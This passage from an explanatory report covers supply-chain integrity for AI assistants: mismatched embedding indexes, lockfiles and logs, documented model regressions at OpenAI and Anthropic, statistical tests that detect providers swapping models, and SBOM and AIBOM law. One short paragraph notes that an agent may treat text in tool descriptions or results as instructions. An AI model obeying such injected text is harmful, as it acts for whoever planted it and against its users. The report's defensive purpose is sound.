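The index scores each passage by multiplying its numbers by the question's numbers and adding the results. With the old model, the passage about returns scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the passage about delivery scores 0.1. The new model converts the question to (0.1, 0.9), but the index still holds the old model's numbers for the passages. The passage about returns now scores 0.1 and the passage about delivery scores 0.9, so the index picks the wrong one. If the new model had also processed the passages, the scores would be the same as before.

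The delivery passage gives customers 14 days to report a missing parcel. The assistant reads it and tells the customer that she has 14 days to return her order, although the policy allows 30. The reply is fluent and quotes a real document. No program reports an error, because the index received two numbers, the number it was built to accept, and found the closest match. A new model that produced three numbers would have done less harm, because the index would probably have rejected them and somebody would have noticed within minutes.

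The retailer's monitoring will not reveal the mistake either, because it measures speed and error messages, and both look normal. Customers may not complain, since those who believe the assistant will keep goods they could have returned.

### A lockfile and a log for the whole assistant

Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for AI systems. Lockfiles usually pin packages, but this one would pin every part of the assistant and record which parts have to match.

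| Part | Pinned to | Has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and tokenizer | Hash of each file | Each other |
| Adapter | Hash of the file | The base model's hash |
| Retrieval index | Copy made on 1 October | The embedding model's hash |
| Prompt template | Version 14 | The base model and the expected reply format |
| Filter | Rule set 8 | Nothing |
| Serving software | Hash of the container image | The type of chip and its driver |

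The lockfile would also contain settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the model chooses less likely words. When the assistant starts, software would compare the embedding model's hash with the one recorded for the index and stop if they differed. This check would have prevented the wrong answer about returns.

The check works because someone knew about the coupling and wrote it down. It works less well for the prompt template, because comparing version numbers cannot show whether a new model will still reply in the format the retailer's code expects. To find that out, someone has to run the new model with the template and look at the replies.

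A log helps with problems that the lockfile did not prevent. For each reply, the server records the versions of the model, prompt, index and filter, along with the settings. Suppose the retailer replaces both the index and the filter in the same fortnight, and the answers get worse. Staff check 800 replies and sort them by version:

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old index | 6 of 200 poor | 7 of 200 poor |
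| New index | 23 of 200 poor | 24 of 200 poor |

With either filter, the share of poor replies rises from about 3% to about 12% when the new index is used, so the index is the likely cause. If the retailer had replaced both at the same time, two of the four boxes would be empty and engineers could not tell from the log which change was responsible. They would then have to put back one old part at a time and repeat the questions, which they can do only if they kept the old parts.

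According to Cesarano and Monperrus, mainstream serving software neither tags replies in this way nor monitors them for gradual changes. It could track reply length, how often the model refuses a request, or how often a search of the index finds a relevant passage, and compare any shift with the list of recent changes.

Neither the lockfile nor the log works fully when the retailer rents its model from a provider. The lockfile can contain the model's name, but the retailer has no file to hash and no copy to go back to. The log can record only the name that the provider's service reports. Some large providers let customers request a dated version of a model, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the problem when they write that no version selector exists. But with a dated version, the retailer still has only the provider's promise about the weights and learns little about the software that runs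 them. The provider can also withdraw the version. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest contracts under which the provider commits cryptographically to a particular state of the model.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 the same questions in March and June 2023. In their best-known result, which Cesarano and Monperrus cite, the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

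Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first draft had tested only prime numbers, so a model that couldn't identify primes could still score very high or very low, depending on whether it tended to answer "prime" or "not prime". The 84% and 51% come from a later version that also included non-prime numbers. If half the numbers are prime, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

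The study also reported that GPT-4 had become worse at producing code that ran without editing. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version often put formatting marks around its code. The study's test counted this as a failure even if the code was correct.

The critics were right that these results do not show that the model became less capable. But a company whose software sent GPT-4's replies straight to another program still had a real problem in June. Its code relied on the old format, and nobody had recorded that.

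### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Replies can also change without the provider intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic attributes all three to the systems that run the models.

From 5 August, one fault sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers misrouted many more, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others,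 because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to get the same server again. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Another fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text, so an English reply could contain Thai or Chinese characters. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, but only on Anthropic's own service.

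The remaining fault was in a compiler. To choose the next token, the chips must all identify the same tokens as the most probable. The model calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler used 32-bit numbers for some steps. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most probable token sometimes dropped off the list. Anthropic had already worked around the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

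The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the compiler used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and with certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests this method returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company later switched to an exact method, which was hardly any slower.

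Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. One reason, according to the company, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that marks only the final result can miss it. The scores also varied a lot from run to run. Even with perfect marking, a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect, on average, fewer than two questions in a test of 200, and none if the test ran on servers without the fault. Anthropic now plans to run its evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

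Complaints were also hard to interpret. The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, while many users saw nothing wrong. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine load change. This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders cannot check the company's statement that it never lowers quality because of heavy demand. But the account is more believable because it describes several of the company's mistakes in detail.

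### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026 Claude Code got worse even though the service that runs the models worked normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the product around the models.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before it answered, because long waits made the program look frozen. It restored the old setting on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March it introduced a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once from sessions that had long been idle, to make them cheaper to resume. A bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of replies. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but scores later fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set,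 and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The bug that deleted the reasoning had passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of tests. It occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic's staff to reproduce.

Users outside Anthropic had noticed the decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files saved by Claude Code and found that Claude had become more likely to start editing code before studying it. The symptoms she found closely match those in Anthropic's account, though that account does not confirm everything in her analysis. Her logs were good evidence that something had changed, but they could not show which of Anthropic's settings was responsible.

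### Testing which model a service runs

A provider might also save money by running a cheaper model under the name of an expensive one. The retailer wants to know whether a service is running exactly the model it advertises, whereas the parentage tests in the previous section check whether one model descends from another.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set comes from the service and the other from a trusted copy of the model. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two honest replies usually differ. The test therefore looks at how similar the replies are on average. It measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token, and then calculates

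distance = (similarity within the trusted set) + (similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets).

If the trusted replies and the service's replies come from the same model, the average similarity is about the same within each set and between the two. If that average is 20 matching tokens, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If the similarity is 20 within the trusted set, 22 within the service's set and only 15 between them, the distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester pools all the replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two sets and counts how often the distance is at least 12.

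In experiments with altered models, including quantized ones, the test detected the alteration in a median of 77.4% of trials, using about ten replies to each of roughly 25 prompts. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even on a topic that the new training data did not cover. It was much less effective at detecting the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven gave replies that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. Some services' replies were further from the original than a different model's would have been. Quantization, a hidden watermark or a wrongly implemented setting can have the same effect, so these results do not prove that anyone cheated.

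*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave measurably different replies from the official models on two sets of questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled replies.

A provider that swaps models for only one request in ten is harder to catch. Honest providers also differ, because they choose their own temperatures, add system prompts or discourage repetition, usually without telling anyone. A test strict enough to detect a few swapped replies may therefore flag honest providers too, and loosening it to allow for all their differences may stop it from catching any dishonest ones.

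*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. Changes such as a higher temperature shift all the replies together, whereas a substitute model produces some replies that stand out from the rest. The tester runs the advertised model on a separate computer and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

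If the expected surprise is 60, the standard deviation is 10 and the actual surprise is 95, then z is 3.5. The tester first looks for the temperature at which z averages about zero across the whole batch, which removes most of the shared shift. The tester then counts the replies with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

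The method's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that appeared to be honest. When a provider swapped one reply in ten, the method used 200 requests and caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. It was least effective when the substitute was an older release of the same model. When that release came from its developer's own service with default settings, the method never caught a swap of one reply in ten, even with 400 requests. TokenRhythm also compared two earlier tests, one of them by Gao and colleagues, and neither caught any swaps at that rate, although the company had adapted both tests itself.

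At a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, a retailer that tested an honest service weekly would wrongly accuse it three or four times a year, so the retailer should repeat a test before acting on the result. *API-TAIL* also needs the weights of the advertised model, so it can't be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT. For those, the retailer can use Gao's method to compare this month's replies with last month's. That method would have had little chance of detecting Anthropic's routing fault in its early weeks, when fewer than one request in a hundred went to the wrong server.

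### Components chosen while the program runs

So far we have assumed that somebody chose the assistant's parts before a customer used it. An **agent** is a program in which a model decides what to do next and calls tools to do it. Some agents can look for new tools as they work, and they may also load skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with code, for particular tasks.

Suppose a customer sends a warranty form in an unusual file format. The retailer's agent finds a package on PyPI that can read it, installs the newest version and runs it. An inventory made that morning would not list the package, and if the agent works in a temporary container, the package may be gone by evening. The newest version could also be malicious, as LiteLLM's once was.

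Even a tool that installs nothing can change the agent's behaviour. The model reads each tool's description to decide when and how to use it, so a new description works much like a new line in the prompt. The tool's results also enter the prompt, and the model may treat text in them as instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend giving an agent as few permissions as possible, running its tools in isolation, asking a person to approve important actions and recording what the agent does.

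Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code gives an idea of how much there is to record. InfoQ reports that her 6,852 session files contained 234,760 tool calls, or about 34 per session. Most were probably ordinary steps such as reading or editing a file, and the total does not show how many involved a component that was absent at the start. But a person asked to approve every call would have faced about 34 requests in an average session, and would probably have stopped reading them.

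The retailer can instead let the agent choose only from an approved list of packages and skills, each with a fixed hash. The retailer then knows in advance everything the agent could install, and can check a log to see what it installed. The agent will fail on the warranty form if no approved package can read it. If a tool runs on another company's server, the retailer can lock the tool's address and description, but that company can still change what the tool does.

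## Component records, disclosure duties and responsibility

The retailer can lock and log the parts on its own servers. It depends on records written by its suppliers to know what happened to those parts earlier, and it can check some statements in those records much more easily than others. European law is beginning to require such records, while the US government has stopped insisting on them.

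### An SBOM entry for a library

Most suppliers write SBOMs in SPDX or CycloneDX. According to *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023), SPDX began as a way of managing open-source licences, while CycloneDX concentrates on security. Either can describe docreader, the imaginary package that extracts text from documents:

| Information | SPDX 3 field | CycloneDX field | Entry | Can the retailer check it? |
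|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | name, packageVersion | name, version | docreader 2.6 | Yes, with the hash |
| Identifier | packageUrl | purl | pkg:pypi/docreader@2.6 | Yes, by looking it up on PyPI |
| Hash | verifiedUsing | hashes | 7d1f… | Yes, if it has the file |
| Producer | originatedBy | manufacturer | Docreader project | Partly: PyPI shows which account owns the package, but not who controls the account |
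| Licence | hasDeclaredLicense | licenses | MIT | Partly: copied code inside may have other terms |
| Dependencies | dependsOn | dependencies | zipkit 1.4 | Partly: it can confirm zipkit, but not that the list is complete |
| Stage at which the author made the list | sbomType | lifecycles | During the build | No |

CISA and its partners now expect a component list to include 17 pieces of information, ten of which were not in the 2021 version of their guidance. The additions include the hash, the licence and the stage at which the author made the list. Authors who leave something out should state whether they do not know it or are withholding it. The guidance also suggests listing code that a programmer has copied from another project as if it were a modified copy of that project. This works only if the programmer tells somebody about the copying.

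CISA wants an SBOM to be complete enough that recipients can conclude a product is unaffected by a new flaw in any component the SBOM doesn't list. That would be very useful, but it is also the riskiest way to use an SBOM, because popular generators often miss most of a project's packages. CISA used to advise tolerating mistakes, but it dropped that advice on the grounds that recipients can now expect SBOM data to be accurate. The generator tests described earlier do not support that confidence.

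### An AIBOM entry for a fine-tuned model

The entry for a model has to cover much more history. For Helpdesk, the imaginary model that a software company fine-tuned from Pupil, it might look like this:

| Information | SPDX 3 field | CycloneDX field | Entry | Can the retailer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | typeOfModel | modelArchitecture | Transformer, 8 billion weights | Yes, from the file |
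| Hash of the weights | verifiedUsing | hashes | c40a… | Yes, if it has the file |
| Parent model | descendantOf | pedigree | Pupil | Partly, by comparing weights |
| Training data | trainedOn | datasets | Clients' conversations, private | No |
| Training method | informationAboutTraining | approach | Supervised fine-tuning | No |
| Test results | metric | quantitativeAnalysis | 94% on 500 questions | Only if the company shares the questions |
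| Known limits | limitation | considerations | English only | Partly: tests may reveal other limits, but cannot show that there are no more |

The retailer can check the entries about the file, but it has to trust most of the entries about the file's history. If it rents the model, it cannot check the entries about the file either.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI in May 2026. It lists 50 voluntary elements in seven groups, which cover the document itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. These elements supplement the ordinary SBOM and do not replace it (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026).

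The G7 list would fill one gap in Helpdesk's history. It covers models used in distillation, so Pupil's entry should name Tutor, the model that wrote its training answers. But this information would go in a general description of Pupil, alongside its abilities and weaknesses, where software may have trouble extracting it. The list also includes a hash of each dataset, which an auditor with access to the conversations could use to confirm that they are the ones on record. The retailer will never see the conversations, so the hash doesn't help it.

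The working group considered but left out an element for how much an AI system can decide on its own, although it recognised that this autonomy affects how much damage a compromised system can do. SPDX 3 already has a field for autonomy. None of the 50 elements specifically records which parts have to match, so a complete SBOM for AI could still describe an assistant whose retrieval index was built with an embedding model it no longer uses.

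### What the law requires

These are the main duties as of December 2026:

| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, SBOM | The same companies | Draw up an SBOM | 11 December 2027 |
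| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Inform companies that build on their models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on sale by then) |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Makers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers | Agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law |
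| US memorandum M-26-05 | Federal agencies | Decide for themselves whether to ask for SBOMs and attestations | 23 January 2026 |

The EU's Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so the dates for Article 25 are later than in the original Act.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements". The retailer's website would normally fall outside it. But if the retailer puts the assistant in a shopping app that people in the EU can download, the retailer may count as the app's manufacturer under the Act.

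The required SBOM must cover at least a product's top-level dependencies, which are the packages its makers chose directly. This is a much lower standard than CISA's, which includes transitive dependencies at any depth. If a product used Log4j only through another library, an SBOM that met the European minimum could leave Log4j out, and so would not have helped anyone find the Log4j flaw. The manufacturer must still deal with flaws in its components.

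Customers also have no right to see the list. According to *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, the manufacturer does not have to publish it but must give it to the authorities if they make a reasoned request. Under the Act's wording in CRA Guide's *Software Bill of Materials*, the manufacturer has to tell users where to find the SBOM only if it decides to share it.

For most products, the manufacturer checks compliance itself and, under the official text on EUR-Lex, can declare on its sole responsibility that the product meets the rules. Products in the stricter of the two "important" classes always need an outside assessor. National authorities can also act against a product that complies with the rules but still presents a significant risk.

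The reporting rules set tighter deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw, a full notification within 72 hours of learning of it, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users.

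ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that organisations that support open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they take part in developing the product. The duty also covers old products. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but does not require the manufacturer to search everything it has ever sold. A company must report what it knows, but one with poor records may never find out that a flaw in a library affects its product. The reporting duty starts 15 months before the duty to keep an SBOM.

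### The AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act gives the retailer a right to information about a model, even if the retailer only rents access to it. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models enough information to understand what they can and cannot do. Annex XII sets out the minimum, including the model's tasks, release date, design, number of weights and licence. It also requires information about the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected the data.

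Unlike the G7 list, Annex XII does not require a hash of the weights or the names of parent and teacher models. The retailer could therefore receive everything it is owed and still be unable to identify its copy of the model or trace the models it was derived from. The provider can also protect its trade secrets.

Under Article 53, a provider that publishes a model's weights, design and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the Annex XII information, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. The provider still has to publish a summary of the training content. This exception makes sense only if people can learn enough from the published files, but they cannot read a model's training history from its weights.

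Fine-tuning creates another gap. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Helpdesk's makers would be far below that threshold, so Article 53 would not require them to document the private conversations they added. Cursor would probably be above it with Composer 2. If only a quarter of that model's computing went into its base, Kimi K2.5, the later training used three times as much as the base.

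Article 25 applies only to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, so it would not normally cover the retailer's assistant. If the retailer adapted the same model to rank applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then take on all of a provider's duties, including having a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it required. Suppliers of free and open-source components do not have to sign such an agreement unless the component is a general-purpose model.

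### US federal policy

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the government to buy safer software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) recounts what followed. NIST published a set of secure development practices, and memos in 2022 and 2023 told agencies to obtain from each supplier its own attestation that it followed them. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM but did not have to.

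In January 2025 Biden ordered officials to write the attestations into federal purchasing rules. The Trump administration later withdrew that plan, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). In January 2026, Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office, cancelled the requirement that agencies collect attestations. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware. They may continue to use the attestation form and may write contracts that require an SBOM on request.

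The memo is better than the old policy on one technical point. Under the memo, an agency that asks a cloud platform for an SBOM should ask for one that describes the environment in which the service is running, which would include files that reach the server only after the build.

The change leaves some federal rules in place. Since 2023, for example, makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the US Food and Drug Administration an SBOM when they apply to sell a new device.

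### How much suppliers write down

A Linux Foundation survey of about 400 organisations, cited in *BOMs Away!*, estimated that 78% would use SBOMs in 2022 and 88% in 2023. Another study cited in the paper examined more than 24,000 public C and C++ projects and found recognisable SBOMs in fewer than ten. Both results could be right, because the survey covered companies' plans and the other study looked for files in open-source projects.

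*BOMs Away!* surveyed 138 practitioners and interviewed eight of them. It identified 12 major challenges, including poor tools, disagreement about what an SBOM should contain, and difficulty keeping SBOMs current and verifying them. The researchers found many participants by searching GitHub for people who had worked on SBOM files, so the group probably knew more about SBOMs than most programmers do. The legal findings depend on a single lawyer.

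Public SBOMs still appear to be rare. In 2025 Oleksii Novikov and colleagues reported that 0.56% of popular GitHub repositories contained an SBOM made for security or compliance rather than to test a tool. This figure undercounts use because many companies send SBOMs privately or attach them to releases.

Records of models have the same problem. Most of the AIBOMs in Erfan and colleagues' study named no dataset. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that publishers filled in the section on training most often and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The retailer most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation, because they would describe what the model does badly.

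Large companies are not necessarily more open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their most important models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. A company could also earn points for a statement that nobody outside it can verify.

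### Arguments about component lists

Supporters mainly argue that an SBOM shortens the search for affected software when somebody announces a flaw. Suppose a company runs 200 programs from 50 suppliers, and somebody finds a serious flaw in zipkit. If the company has an SBOM for every program, one database query might show that nine programs contain the affected version. Without SBOMs, its staff would have to write to all 50 suppliers and wait for answers.

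A supplier can shorten the work further with a **VEX** (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, which states whether a known flaw affects a particular product. If suppliers report that six of the nine programs never use the flawed part of zipkit, staff can start with the other three. But staff have to trust the suppliers' analysis, and methods for finding unreachable code can be wrong. CISA says SBOMs significantly improve response times, but gives no figures. A faster response seems very likely for programs with accurate lists, and Log4Shell showed how slow a search can be without them.

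In their January 2025 paper on the software understanding gap, CISA and three other US agencies judged SBOMs, software monitoring and attestations useful but insufficient for national security systems and critical infrastructure. They wrote that operators rely on all three because they lack better technical methods. They also complained that suppliers often describe components vaguely or leave them out, so evaluators skip parts they should examine.

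The verdict is reasonable, but narrower than some critics of SBOMs might like. The agencies did not conclude that operators could do without SBOMs, and CISA has since asked for more detailed ones. To understand how a power station's software behaves, an evaluator still needs to know what is in it. The retailer has less at stake than a power station, and could reasonably accept weaker evidence for an assistant that cannot make payments.

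Suppliers object that a component list can reveal trade secrets. This objection is fairly weak for ordinary libraries, because the list does not contain the supplier's own code and many open-source licences already require the supplier to credit the authors whose code it uses. CISA's guidance also allows suppliers to restrict access to an SBOM and mark information as withheld. The objection is stronger for models. A company's choice of training data may be one of its main advantages over competitors, and naming a dataset may also expose it to a copyright claim. Suppliers therefore have the most reason to withhold details of training data, which are also the hardest for recipients to discover for themselves. An independent auditor could examine these details under a confidentiality agreement, but recipients would then have to trust the auditor.

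Suppliers also worry that attackers will use the lists to find products with known flaws. Supporters reply that attackers can already take a program apart or try an attack on it, whereas defenders need to know about every affected product. This reply is convincing for programs that anyone can download, but less so for a hosted service, because outsiders cannot inspect its server and could learn something new from a leaked SBOM. Suppliers of hosted services therefore have a good reason to control who receives the list, but not to avoid making one.

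The dispute about cost is harder to settle. Vought calls the old federal rules "unproven and burdensome" and argues that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, replies that SAFECode, the industry group he heads, did not find the attestation especially burdensome. He thinks a company with a mature security programme already produces most of the necessary evidence. His group's main concern was that the form covered too few of NIST's practices. But a small supplier may not have such a programme, so the same form could cost it much more. For this reason, the EU plans a simplified documentation form for small companies.

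CISA warns that when a service changes many times a day, sending a new SBOM after every change could overwhelm both the provider and the customer. The provider could instead let customers' software request the current SBOM when needed.

### When no one sees the whole chain

Even complete records would not settle who is responsible for a failure. Suppose the retailer's assistant refuses valid returns more often when customers write in poor English. The makers of Pupil say they never intended it for customer service. The makers of Helpdesk blame the retailer's prompt, which tells the assistant to be strict. The retailer says it has never seen the conversations used to train Helpdesk. All three statements may be true, because the fault may come from the combination.

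When many people contribute to a system, the person whose action directly caused a harm may not be the one who made the important decisions. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its makers reused software from an earlier machine but left out the separate safety hardware that had hidden the same kind of error there. Hospitals reported accidents, but the manufacturer was slow to accept that the machine could have caused them.

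Nissenbaum wrote mostly about people in a few organisations. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that AI services spread the work across many companies, linked by the data that passes between them. Each company can see only a few steps in either direction, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". The retailer can see Helpdesk's makers, but perhaps not the developer who merged Talker and Shopper, and that developer can't see the retailer's customers. The companies also have unequal power. A large cloud provider can change its service or terms for thousands of customers, but a single customer can rarely negotiate either.

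David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found that this division affects how engineers see their duties. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), they interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many thought the questions in ethics guidelines were outside their control or were somebody else's job, often that of someone earlier or later in the chain. Interviews with 27 people cannot show how common this attitude is, but it could let problems go unnoticed. An engineer who builds a general-purpose part may know nothing about its eventual use, and the engineer who uses it may assume that its maker has already checked for problems.

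A court can avoid some of this difficulty by holding the company that deals with the customer responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from a man whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. He didn't have to find out which part of the chatbot had failed. The case would probably worry the retailer, because the tribunal did not decide whether a company held responsible in this way can recover its money from a supplier.

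The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person can claim from the maker of the finished product or of a defective component, and if both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, so a company that uses their library in its product carries the risk. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it would not help a customer who had only lost a refund.

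Companies can also divide responsibility by contract. The retailer might require Helpdesk's makers to announce changes, answer questions about training data, and pay for losses caused by a fault in the model. But however strict the contract, Helpdesk's makers cannot disclose that Tutor produced Pupil's training answers if Pupil's developer never recorded it. A small supplier may also be unable to pay for a large loss. Most open-source licences disclaim responsibility, so the retailer has no contractual claim against the volunteer who quantized its model.

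The four US agencies urge manufacturers to have a trusted third party certify their products. An independent auditor can inspect private records and is less likely than the supplier to overlook an embarrassing fault, particularly if the supplier does not choose or pay the auditor. However, an audit of Helpdesk would cover its makers and whatever they received from Pupil's developer, but not the retailer's prompt or index. It would also go out of date when somebody changed the model.

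*Utilizing SBOM for Transparent AI Risk Communication*, by Helmer, Fink and Poretschkin, considers using SBOMs to pass on possible risks, and advice on reducing them, along the whole chain. Helpdesk's makers could then warn the retailer that they had tested the model only on fluent English. The retailer could test it on messages from less fluent customers before putting it into service. If the retailer ignored the warning, it could no longer claim it had no way of knowing about the risk.
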